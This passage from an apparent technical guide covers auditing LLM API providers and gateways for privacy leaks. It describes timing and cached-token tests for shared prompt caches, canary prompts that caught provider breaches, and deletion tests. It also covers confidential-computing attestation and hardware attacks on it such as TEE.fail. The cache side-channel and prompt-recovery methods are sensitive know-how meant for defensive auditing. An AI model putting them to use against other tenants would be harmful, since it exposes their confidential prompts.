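3. B sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters as A's and a new ending. If the accounts share a cache, this request should be a hit.
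4. The tester repeats these steps, taking the measurements in random order, until it has 250 times for expected hits and 250 for misses.

Common tokenizers turn each of these letters into one token, which keeps all the prompts equally long. Two random prompts have less than one chance in $10^{25}$ of sharing their first 15 tokens, so a hit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The repeats in step 2 help when the provider spreads requests over many machines. With ten servers and random routing, one request from A puts the prompt on one server, while 25 requests put it on about 93% of them on average.

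To compare the two sets of times, Gu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the delays. It looks for the moment at which the expected hits are furthest ahead of the misses:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right],$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of answers that have arrived by time $t$. From $D$ the tester gets a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the accounts don't share a cache. For 250 times on each side, it is roughly

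$$p \approx e^{-250D^2}.$$

Suppose 70% of the expected hits arrive within 0.3 seconds, but only 40% of the misses do. If this is the largest gap, $D$ is 0.30 and $p$ is about 2 in 10 billion.

Gu and colleagues report sharing only if $p$ is below one in 100 million, and divide that threshold further when they run several tests on the same service. This makes false alarms very unlikely, but it also misses occasional sharing. $D$ has to reach about 0.27 to meet the threshold. If only one in five of B's requests lands on a server that holds A's prompt, $D$ will be around 0.2 and the audit will usually miss the sharing.

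The largest version of the test uses 27 requests per sample, namely one miss, 25 requests from A and one attempted hit:

$$250 \times 27 \times 5{,}000 = 33{,}750{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

At the time, these 34 million tokens cost between $1.69 and $8.44, at $0.05 to $0.25 per million. At the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the same test would cost $270 before discounts or surcharges for caching. Gu and colleagues start with one request from A instead of 25, which needs only 3.75 million tokens, and stop as soon as they get a significant result.

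The tester should first run the audit with one account, using it both to send the prompts and to check whether they were cached. If the test can't detect caching within one account, a negative result between two accounts isn't evidence that their caches are separate. The tester should also look for a processing time in the response headers, because it excludes network noise. More than half of the services in the study included one, often without documenting it.

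In September and October 2024, the audit detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and caches shared between customers at 7. Gu and colleagues reported the results to the providers in October and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation, so the results don't describe those services today.

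OpenAI shared a cache between organisations for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, but only within an organisation for its chat model GPT-4o mini. A buyer therefore has to test each model it uses. A provider can also cache prompts and still pass the audit, which found no caching at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek announced the feature in 2024 and Song's team detected cache hits there with documents of 12,000 tokens or more.

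### Gateways that share a credential

Gateways can undo the separation that providers have since added. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this between 12 November and 8 December 2025 on OpenRouter, a gateway that by default uses its own credentials to log in to many model providers.

Fahey reached the same three providers by three routes and compared two accounts on each. Each prompt had 4,096 tokens, and the first 3,891 matched. Fahey timed the answers and also read the count of cached tokens where a provider reported one.

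| Provider | Directly | Through OpenRouter's credentials | Through OpenRouter with the customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached tokens in every request that reported a count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Hits faster on average, at 0.386 seconds against 0.428 ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-15}$) | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

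The OpenAI result is the weakest. Fahey's rule was to report sharing from token counts only if more than half of the requests showed it, and only 4.8% did. But the prompts were random, so even one hit needs an explanation, and sharing is the obvious one. The timing test did not detect the sharing (p = 0.61).

Where a service reports cached-token counts, they are better evidence than response times. When one Groq account repeated its own prompts, the counts showed that the cache worked, but the average "hit" took longer than the average miss (0.766 seconds versus 0.460). Fahey's direct test of Groq with two accounts gave a p-value of 0.0083. Someone using the common 1% threshold would have accused Groq of sharing a cache between accounts, although Groq reported no cached tokens for those requests.

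### The four-request test

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that Fahey's comparison shows the exposure but not its exact cause, because a customer who switches to its own key may also get a different route, schedule and set of machines. Sun and colleagues therefore traced how gateways pass on a customer's identity, then changed one part of that identity at a time. Their basic test needs only four requests and a provider that reports cached tokens.

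The tester writes a long random prompt, $P$, and an unrelated one, $P'$. Account A sends $P$, then account B sends $P$, A repeats $P$, and B sends $P'$. These four requests produce a list of four cached-token counts, in which $h$ stands for any count above zero.

| Counts | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0, h, h, 0 | B read an entry that A's request created |
| 0, 0, h, 0 | The cache worked, but B did not read A's entry on this attempt |
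| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The service formed no cache entry or didn't report one, so the test failed |
| 0, h, h, h | B gets a count even for new text, perhaps because every prompt begins with the same hidden instructions |

In the 0, h, h, 0 pattern, B's cached tokens must have come from A's request, because B had never sent $P$ before. The final zero shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for everything. A single such result shows that B could detect A's prompt on that route at that time.

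The pattern 0, 0, h, 0 doesn't prove isolation. The provider may have sent B's request to a machine without A's entry, or the gateway may have chosen a different provider for it. The hit on the third request is also ambiguous, because B's request may have cached its own copy of $P$ after missing, and A may then have read that copy. In that case the accounts do share a cache. A buyer can reduce this doubt by having A send $P$ twice and having B send it only after A gets a hit.

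Repeating the test with new prompts helps detect sharing that happens only occasionally. If B succeeds 4.8% of the time, as in Fahey's OpenAI test, a single trial will miss the sharing 95 times in 100. The buyer would need 61 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Those trials take 244 requests, which cost less than $4 at 2,000 tokens each and $8 per million tokens. The buyer should also swap the accounts, because a request on one route may be able to read what a request on another wrote, but not the reverse.

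The test works only if the prompt is longer than the provider's minimum for caching and the gateway sends all four requests to the same provider. Anthropic caches a prompt only when the request enables caching. The tester also has to finish before the cache entry expires, which can happen after five minutes.

### How much the gateway findings matter

Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer its own provider credential by default, and when customers shared a credential, all five let one customer read another's cache entries at both providers. On OpenRouter, they tested 28 model labels covering 80.5% of the traffic that qualified for the study. On 12 of those labels, carrying 33.7% of the volume, one account could read another's cache entries. The other 16 labels may be safe, or the lookups may have failed.

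Most attackers can use this only to confirm a text they already have. But attackers can often guess the beginning of a prompt, because coding agents put the same public instructions before every user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode and found between 1,559 and 8,794 reproducible tokens in each.

Reading unknown text is harder. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a target they had planted, with the equivalent of four options at each position (16 bits in total). Ordinary text has many thousands of possible tokens at each position, so recovering a stranger's text would be much harder than this test. To separate the victim's entries from those created by their own guesses, the researchers ran the same guesses without a victim. They also found that rate limits, unstable routing and coarse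 token counts can stop such an attack, but these are incidental features of a service and may change without notice.

OpenRouter has said little in public about the problem. Fahey first contacted the company on 14 November 2025. It acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after receiving an invitation. *KeyPooling* shows that sharing still existed on some routes in 2026. OpenRouter's announcement of 22 November, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), covers stolen prompts and broken retention promises but does not mention shared caches.

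### Why a large gateway has to share

A gateway can't solve this problem by creating more keys if all those keys open the same cache. What counts is the number of domains, meaning separate caches whose boundaries the provider enforces. If a gateway has $N$ customers and $D$ domains, and $N > D$, at least two customers must share one. The fullest domain has at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{D} \right\rceil$$

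customers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service and allows an organisation 100 workspaces. A gateway with 1,000 customers and one Anthropic organisation must therefore put at least ten customers in at least one workspace. It could give 99 customers their own workspaces, but the other 901 would share the last one. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, caches are separated only by organisation, so all 1,000 customers would share one. The same applies to OpenAI, which doesn't let customers simply buy more organisations online.

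Customers can avoid this sharing by bringing their own keys, since each customer then has a separate domain. The gateway can instead add a salt derived from the customer's login, but every later step has to preserve it. In the experiments, an inner gateway overwrote the salt and restored the sharing that an outer gateway had prevented, so a buyer should ask whether its gateway forwards requests to another.

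Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests and estimated that adding the salt only after the public instructions raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%. Expense is therefore a weak reason for a gateway not to do this.

A customer can also protect itself, without waiting for a fix at the gateway, by putting a long, secret random string at the top of its instructions. Its own requests will still match each other, but an outsider who doesn't know the string can't match anything after it. The customer should use the four-request test to check that this works on its route. Fahey regarded OpenAI's cache keys as a hint about which server to use, with no guarantee of separation, while OpenAI's current documentation describes them as a protection between clients. The customer can check this by running the same test with a different key for each account.

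### Planting secrets in prompts

A buyer can put canaries in its prompts to look for a thief who copies prompts as they arrive. Cache tests can't detect this kind of theft. In the largest published canary test, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts with canaries to AI services and found break-ins at three providers (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

The test ran from July to November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists the bait as Amazon cloud keys, host names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else. The keys were real but belonged to empty accounts that recorded every use. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could match each use to its prompt, model, gateway and privacy setting.

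Dragos also mapped the companies that handled each request. It included a link to an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages, which can reveal the route because each gateway tends to wrap the next one's message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

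In the largest break-in, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 cloud keys, each of which had appeared in a single request. Within hours, the attacker was testing some of the keys, searching the accounts for more secrets and trying to create new users. None of the three providers knew about its break-in until Dragos reported it. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

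Other canaries went off without a break-in. On a marketplace where individuals resell model access, some sellers recorded their customers' prompts. One person in France tried to log in to a server with passwords from two prompts, typing each attempt by hand. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

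### From an alarm to a cause

Dragos has a strong case that the keys in the October break-in were stolen at or very near the provider. If they had leaked from Dragos's own records, keys for other providers should also have turned up. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's network. Copying at an outside company that handles the provider's incoming traffic could produce the same pattern. In another case, one rented server used secrets from two providers almost at once. This suggests that a single attacker stole from both, though someone could also have bought the stolen data.

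The fetched links are much more ambiguous. The Chinese model developer MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November, after OpenRouter's announcement. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) recounts MiniMax's statement that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in a log and opened some automatically. The company said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else, apart from the opened links. It has deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

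If MiniMax is the lab that Dragos described, this could also explain a strange episode in the study. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, someone posted the link in a work chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters. An employee investigating the complaint could have found the full link by searching the security log for those characters, so the episode doesn't prove KBY Technologies' claim that someone was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. Even if only the security log held the link, part of a request marked zero retention had been kept for more than three weeks.

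The kind of alarm therefore matters when a buyer decides what to do about it.

| Alarm | Strength | Explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A system opens a planted link within seconds | Weak | A security scanner, a link preview or the model's own browsing tool |
| Someone opens the link days later | Moderate evidence that a copy exists | A log that stores links but not whole prompts |
| Someone tries a planted cloud key | Strong evidence that someone extracted a secret | A leak from the buyer's own systems; a scanner that checks whether keys are live |
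| Someone uses the key to create accounts or search for data | Very strong evidence of theft | A leak from the buyer's own systems |

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one model at one provider), in some cases as a precaution. Citing a social media post, Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the three providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter hasn't confirmed this, and nobody has established that they are the same three that Dragos found. OpenRouter says it will now run similar tests itself and check whether providers forward requests to other companies.

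### Running a smaller canary test

A buyer can follow the same method with a few hundred prompts instead of two million, or keep a small number running permanently alongside its real traffic.

1. Create cloud keys in an empty account with no permissions and full logging, or use a service that supplies canaries.
2. Use each canary for one provider, route, model and privacy setting. Record this somewhere that the application sending the prompts can't read.
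3. Create a similar number of canaries and never send them. Store them with the others. If one of these goes off, the leak is probably in the buyer's own systems.
4. Put each canary into realistic text, such as a configuration file that the model has to explain. Switch off web browsing and other tools, so that the model doesn't trigger the alarm itself.
5. Send the same kind of prompt directly and through the gateway, with different canaries. If only the gateway's canaries go off, the gateway or something it connects to is the likely cause.
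6. When reporting an alarm, reveal only part of the secret. If someone later uses the whole of it, they must have had another copy.

A thief who copies traffic only now and then is more likely to copy a canary if the buyer sends them often. Suppose an attacker records requests for three separate hours in a 30-day month. A buyer who sends one canary a day at a random time has about a 12% chance of having at least one recorded, while hourly canaries make it certain. The alerts should stay on for months because a careful thief can wait before using a stolen key, although the security blogger hrbrmstr reported in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) that thieves took canary keys from decoy servers and tried some of them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds.

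### Testing document search

To test whether a document index leaks data between accounts, a customer needs an invented fact that nobody could guess. The customer might use account A to upload a maintenance manual for a fictional pump with a random eight-digit part number, then ask for the number to confirm that the service has indexed the document. The customer then asks the same question from account B. If account B gets the right number, the index is leaking, since a guess would have only a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

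B's account should contain a few documents on other subjects, because the service might not run a search if the account is empty. If B has many manuals for similar pumps, they could fill the results and hide A's document even if the tenant filter is missing. The tester should ask for the sources as well as the answer, because the search can return A's document without any sign of it in the answer.

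The tester then repeats the question through every function that can search, including summaries, exports, shared links and agents. If the permission to test covers it, the tester should also ask B's agent to search A's workspace by its identifier. A secure service will ignore the request. Within one company, the same test with two employees can show whether the assistant respects folder permissions.

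### Testing deletion

To test deletion, A uploads another document with a new number, confirms that the assistant can find it, and then deletes it. A asks for the number in fresh conversations after a minute, an hour and a day, and again when the contract's deletion period ends. The conversations are fresh because the original chat history may still contain the number. A also tries the document's old link and file identifier, and checks whether the agent's memory still holds the number.

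A buyer can use a similar test to check whether cached prompts expire. The buyer sends several different prompts and repeats each one after a different delay. Each delay needs its own prompt because a repeat may put the text back into the cache. If the provider promises to drop entries after 24 hours, the service should report no cached tokens for a prompt repeated after 25 hours. That result would show that the service no longer reuses the entry, but the data may remain in memory until something overwrites it, as it did in the GLM-5.3 leak.

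### Limits of testing from outside

Outside tests cannot show that a provider has erased every copy of a buyer's data. A backup, log or copied disk gives no sign that it exists until someone uses its contents. An employee who reads a prompt but does nothing with it will not trigger a canary. The buyer also cannot tell whether the provider has trained a model on the buyer's text unless the model repeats something recognisable.

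The buyer also can't see where its requests run. Two test accounts may never reach the same machine. Some faults appear only under a rare combination of long prompts, cancelled requests and heavy load, which an outsider can't safely create on a live service. A provider could also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. The provider can address some of these doubts by placing two test accounts on one machine and letting the buyer watch. Remote attestation also lets a client check which software the hardware is running.

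Results also go out of date, because a provider can change its engine or a gateway can start sending requests to a different company at any time. The four-request test is small enough to run every week and whenever the buyer changes its model, gateway or region. If an account that used to return 0, 0, h, 0 returns 0, h, h, 0, the buyer should stop sending confidential text on that route until the provider explains the change.

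## Using confidential computing to verify what a provider runs

Confidential computing uses processor features to hide a program's data from whoever operates the machine. It makes remote attestation possible, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded and a client checks that statement before sending any data. No other practical method lets a customer verify a provider's software remotely. Attestation doesn't show that the software works correctly, so it protects a tenant from the provider's staff much better than from other tenants.

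### From encrypted memory to a signed report

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but the provider's computer has to decrypt the prompt before a model can process it, and an administrator of the machine could then read it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent this with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never receives. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor has a matching mode.

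Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that lets an AI model summarise users' messages without Meta reading them. On its AMD machines, the process works like this:

1. A security processor inside the AMD chip creates the memory key for the virtual machine.
2. It measures the startup software, which means computing a hash of the firmware, the operating system's core and the startup settings. That software then checks the hash of each further component it loads, and compares the graphics processor with reference values from Nvidia.
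3. A user's phone connects and sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the security processor for a signed report.
4. The phone checks the report. If everything matches, it encrypts the messages so that only the holder of the private key can read them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

In simplified form, the report is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\ v,\ H(pk),\ H(b)\big),$$

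where $m$ is the measurement, $v$ the firmware versions, $pk$ the new public key and $b$ a bundle that contains the phone's random number and evidence about the other components. The chip derives the signing key $k$ from a secret fused into it at the factory, and AMD's certificates confirm that $k$ belongs to a genuine AMD chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the hash of $pk$ stops someone on the network from substituting their own key.

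### Public logs and reproducible builds

The measurement is only useful if the client knows which values to accept. A provider that chose them privately could approve a special build that spied on one customer. Meta therefore submits the hash of every release to a log that Cloudflare maintains, and the WhatsApp app won't connect to software that isn't in the log. Meta could still release a malicious build, but its hash would stay in the log. The log is a simple list without the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders prove nobody had altered it, so users also have to trust Cloudflare.

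Someone still has to examine the software behind the hash. A reproducible build makes this easier, because anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and can confirm that the hash matches. Researchers can then read the source instead of taking apart a finished program. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch, and its write-up, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), notes that Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

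A customer who skips the check may still be protected but has no evidence of it, because a fake server with no encrypted memory would look the same. A buyer should therefore ask whether its own software performs the check, and test this by changing one digit of the expected measurement. If the check works, the software will refuse to send the prompt.

If a service handles prompts in several steps, each step needs to be verified. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined Venice, a chat service whose prompts pass through a protected gateway before reaching a graphics processor. Bednar verified the chain through the second machine, but found that the gateway builds its code when it starts, so the attestation doesn't identify the exact code that handles the decrypted prompt.

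### Who offers it and what outsiders can inspect

The largest deployments serve features on phones and other personal devices. Apple has run its Private Cloud Compute on its own chips since 2024. In June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run on Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres. Apple plans to publish all the binaries (the finished programs) for the machines in Google's data centres, as it does for its own, and to give researchers access to live test nodes. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google also worked with Apple on an open-source version of the software that manages the host machines.

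Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for Pixel phones. Outsiders could inspect much less of it at launch. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised hashes of the server programs in a public ledger, but left outside inspection of the attestation evidence to a future release. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the system for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). They explain that the phone relies on Google's internal authorisation service to check the servers. A single rogue administrator shouldn't be able to read users' data, but the data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the underlying AMD platform.

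Among model companies, Cohere has the clearest offer for business customers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that since 16 September customers of Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment, can use confidential computing at no extra charge. Every answer comes with an attestation report. Because the report arrives after the prompt has been sent, it can't protect that prompt, so the customer also needs a check before sending. Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere verifies the environment on every request or only at startup.

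| System | Who can use it | What outsiders can inspect | What remains closed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users of Apple devices | Binaries, research tools and test nodes | Apple was still phasing in the full protections on Google's machines over the summer of 2026 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users of Pixel phones | Hashes of server programs and a summary of an outside audit | Inspection of the attestation evidence, as of November 2025 |
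| WhatsApp's Private Processing | WhatsApp users | Binaries, for eligible researchers, and a public log | Models and system prompts, though the log holds their hashes |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Business customers | Attestation reports, which they can check with open-source tools | The full serving software, which Cohere plans to publish |
| Google Cloud's confidential machines | Businesses that run a model themselves | Whatever software the customer chooses to load | Google's hardware |

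As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer ordinary API customers attestation they can check themselves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the method as technology the company is researching and building. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across several requests while hiding their text from OpenAI's staff. Customers keep the stored text on their own machines or hold the keys to it, but OpenAI doesn't mention a way for them to verify the software that reads it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the use of such methods for safety checks "an open area of exploration".

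Google DeepMind (2026) showed that a leading model can run in an attested environment. Outside evaluators tested Gemini there without seeing its weights or revealing their test questions to Google.

Providers publish little about how much confidential computing slows their services. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, promise "minimal performance impact" on Google Cloud's confidential machines but give no figure. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on an H100, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor.

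A provider may also give up caching to protect privacy, which can slow the service much more. WhatsApp's system keeps no KV cache between requests, so it loses the speed gain from prefix caching.

### Flaws that pass the check

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures, and anything the system loads later can undermine it. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them severe. Four of these show how an attacker could have defeated the protection while the report still passed:

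- The system loaded some settings after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used one to load extra code that recorded every message.
- The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware. The host could have invented a device with permission to read protected memory.
- The client believed the firmware's own statement of its version. Old firmware with known flaws could have claimed to be up to date.
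- The report had no random number from the client. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. The audit made WhatsApp's users safer, but it also suggests that services without such an audit may have similar gaps. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which testers supply bad inputs to see whether the system rejects them.

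Apple has also had to fix a flaw. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* describes CVE-2026-20685, which let an attacker write files with full privileges while an Apple server was starting up.

More recently, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could divert a client's connection, so that the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The attack is possible because the attestation report identifies the software but not the particular machine the client meant to reach. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include WhatsApp's.

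Attackers can also bypass the protected hardware through the software that manages it. In June 2026, someone used a bug in the management interface of Phala, which rents out confidential machines, to change other customers' machines (Phala, *Post-Mortem*, 2026). The attacker installed a startup script that may have read those customers' decrypted secrets (Phala, *Security incident notice*, 2026). In November, Phala disclosed another incident, in which an attacker could read prompts even though the hardware worked as designed, according to Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026).

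### Attacks with access to the hardware

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Researchers had previously estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, used an interposer that costs less than €50 to extract sensitive data from protected servers. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read encrypted data as it passed to and from memory. Both worked only on machines with older DDR4 memory.

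TEE.fail extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that its interposer costs under $1,000. The attack works because the processor produces the same encrypted value each time it writes the same data to the same memory address. An attacker who sees enough examples can build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the originals. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker must also control the core of the host's operating system.

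The researchers recovered secret keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestation reports, even on fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker who steals a signing key can forge a report. The researchers did this to run AI programs on Nvidia processors without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

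The chip makers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' defences. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Schneier objects that people with physical access are exactly the attackers this technology is supposed to stop. A buyer who wants protection from the company that owns the data centre should side with Schneier, because that company's staff can open the server.

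The risk from an outside attacker depends on how well the data centre is guarded. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so a random attacker couldn't just walk in and attach an interposer. A small cloud provider's site in a shared building may be much easier to enter.

Guards at the provider's site aren't enough, though, because an attacker could extract a signing key from their own server. If clients accept a report from any genuine chip, the attacker can set up a fake server anywhere and try to divert traffic to it. Phala (2025) acknowledged after TEE.fail that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program runs. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing a list of its own chips and having clients reject all others. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware it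 uses, and Meta logs the identities of its approved machines. Such a list doesn't help if the attacker has tampered with a machine on it.

Another gap is that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connection to other graphics processors. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of these connections make them hard to tap, and it is considering newer Nvidia hardware that encrypts NVLink.

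### An attested engine with a memory bug

Suppose a provider runs an inference engine inside a confidential virtual machine and publishes its exact build. The engine has a fault like the one behind the GLM-5.3 leak, so certain prompts make it read cache pages left by earlier requests.

1. Alice's client checks the attestation report. The hardware is genuine and the measurement matches the published build, so the client sends a confidential contract.
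2. The engine answers Alice and marks her cache pages as free, but doesn't wipe them.
3. Bob's client carries out the same check, which also passes, and Bob sends a prompt that triggers the fault.
4. The engine reads Alice's old pages and uses them to write Bob's answer. It encrypts the answer so that only Bob can read it.

Bob now has part of Alice's contract, although every check worked correctly. The hardware proved that the published engine was running, but that engine had the bug. Memory encryption does not prevent this leak, because the processor uses one key for the whole virtual machine and the engine inside it handles everyone's data unencrypted.

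Attestation becomes more useful once someone has found the bug. A fixed version has a different measurement, so Alice's client can refuse to send anything to the old one. She no longer has to trust the provider's claim that it has updated every server. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours for this purpose, and each signature on the list expires after 24 hours.

A provider can also design the service to make such leaks less likely. Cohere gives each customer a separate deployment, so leftover data in the engine should belong to the same customer. Turning off the cache between requests, as Meta does, also helps, but the engine may still leave old data in memory.

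Mathematical proof could address the bug directly. Kang describes Verity, a system whose developers proved that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model. The proof also covers how the software reuses private memory, but it applies to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.5. A second system, Bastion, proves that a simple program for running Llama 2 can't create or change files and can write its output only to a designated private channel. Neither proof covers a production engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which serves many customers at once and changes often.

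Incorrect software can also defeat a check in less obvious ways. In an audit of six attested AI services, Kang's team found nine recurring kinds of failure. Some services could pass verification while running a model the customer had not approved, or without evidence that the main processor and graphics processor had worked on the same request.

### Which attackers it keeps out

The table assumes that the client performs the check and refuses to send data if it fails.

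| Attacker | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud administrator, or an intruder who controls the host's software | Strong | They can't read the protected memory, unless the system trusts something it didn't measure |
| A rogue employee of the provider | Strong if clients check a public log | They can't replace the software without changing the measurement |
| The provider as a whole | Partial | It can publish a build that copies prompts, and someone has to inspect the build to notice |
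| Another tenant on the same engine | Weak | A bug in the approved software can still leak data, and so can response times |
| Someone who can open the server | Weak | An interposer can reveal keys and data |
| The chip maker, or a thief with its master keys | None | They can make fake hardware look genuine |
| A thief with the customer's own key, or an attacker who uses prompt injection | None | The approved software treats their requests or text as legitimate |

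Confidential computing therefore helps most when a customer's main worry is the provider's staff or the underlying cloud. A customer who worries more about other tenants should first ask for a separate engine, then use attestation to confirm which version it runs.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Cryptographers have methods that would remove the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer without being able to read either. The method is far too slow for a commercial service. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system, THOR, that produces about 0.2 tokens per second on a graphics processor. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

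Multi-party computation splits the work among several independent companies, so none of them sees the whole prompt unless enough of them cooperate. Anderson and colleagues also consider this infeasible for AI. They estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as producing a digital signature. SPRINT, another system that *OpenPcc* describes, combines multi-party computation with random noise, but the provider has to fine-tune the model before serving it. For now, customers of large hosted models have to let some machine process their prompts in readable form.

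## Choosing between shared, dedicated and self-run deployment

An organisation can use a language model through a gateway, buy access directly from a provider, add stricter settings, pay for dedicated capacity, or run an open model itself. The closer it is to running its own machines, the fewer outsiders can read or leak its text, but the more it has to pay for and maintain. The right choice depends on how sensitive the text is, what the model can do with it, and whether staff can install security fixes promptly, even at weekends.

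### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a clinic drafts 3,000 letters a month, each from 2,000 tokens of notes and instructions, and each draft is 500 tokens long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give the same prices for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The monthly bill is therefore

$$3{,}000 \times \frac{2{,}000 \times 8 + 500 \times 40}{1{,}000{,}000} = 108 \text{ dollars,}$$

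or 3.6 cents a letter. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol would do the same work for $27. Models that reason at length before answering use more output tokens and cost more.

A gateway adds slightly to the cost. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists a fee of 5.5% or 8% on credit purchases, depending on the customer's plan. Paying customers who bring their own key owe OpenRouter no fee on the first $25,000 of model use each month.

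Dedicated capacity is much harder to price. Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises on software contracts, says Microsoft typically requires a minimum of 50 to 100 units for leading models. At an assumed price of $1 per unit per hour, 50 units cost $36,500 a month. It also says reserved units are priced 18–34% below pay-as-you-go, but a customer saves money only by keeping the capacity busy.

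If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and half an engineer's time costs $75,000 a year, running Kimi K2.5 would cost the clinic $14,600 a month for the eight H100s it needs and $6,250 a month for the engineer. At 3.6 cents a letter, the clinic would have to write about 580,000 letters a month before self-running became cheaper. A smaller model on one H100 would cut the hardware bill to about $1,825 a month, but it would need nearly as much of the engineer's time.

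| Arrangement | Risks it removes | Risks it adds | 3,000 letters a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Dependence on a single model company | Another company that sees every prompt, and often a provider account shared with strangers | $114–117 |
| Shared provider interface | The gateway's staff, flaws and shared account | Dependence on one provider, its logs and its isolation between tenants | $108 |
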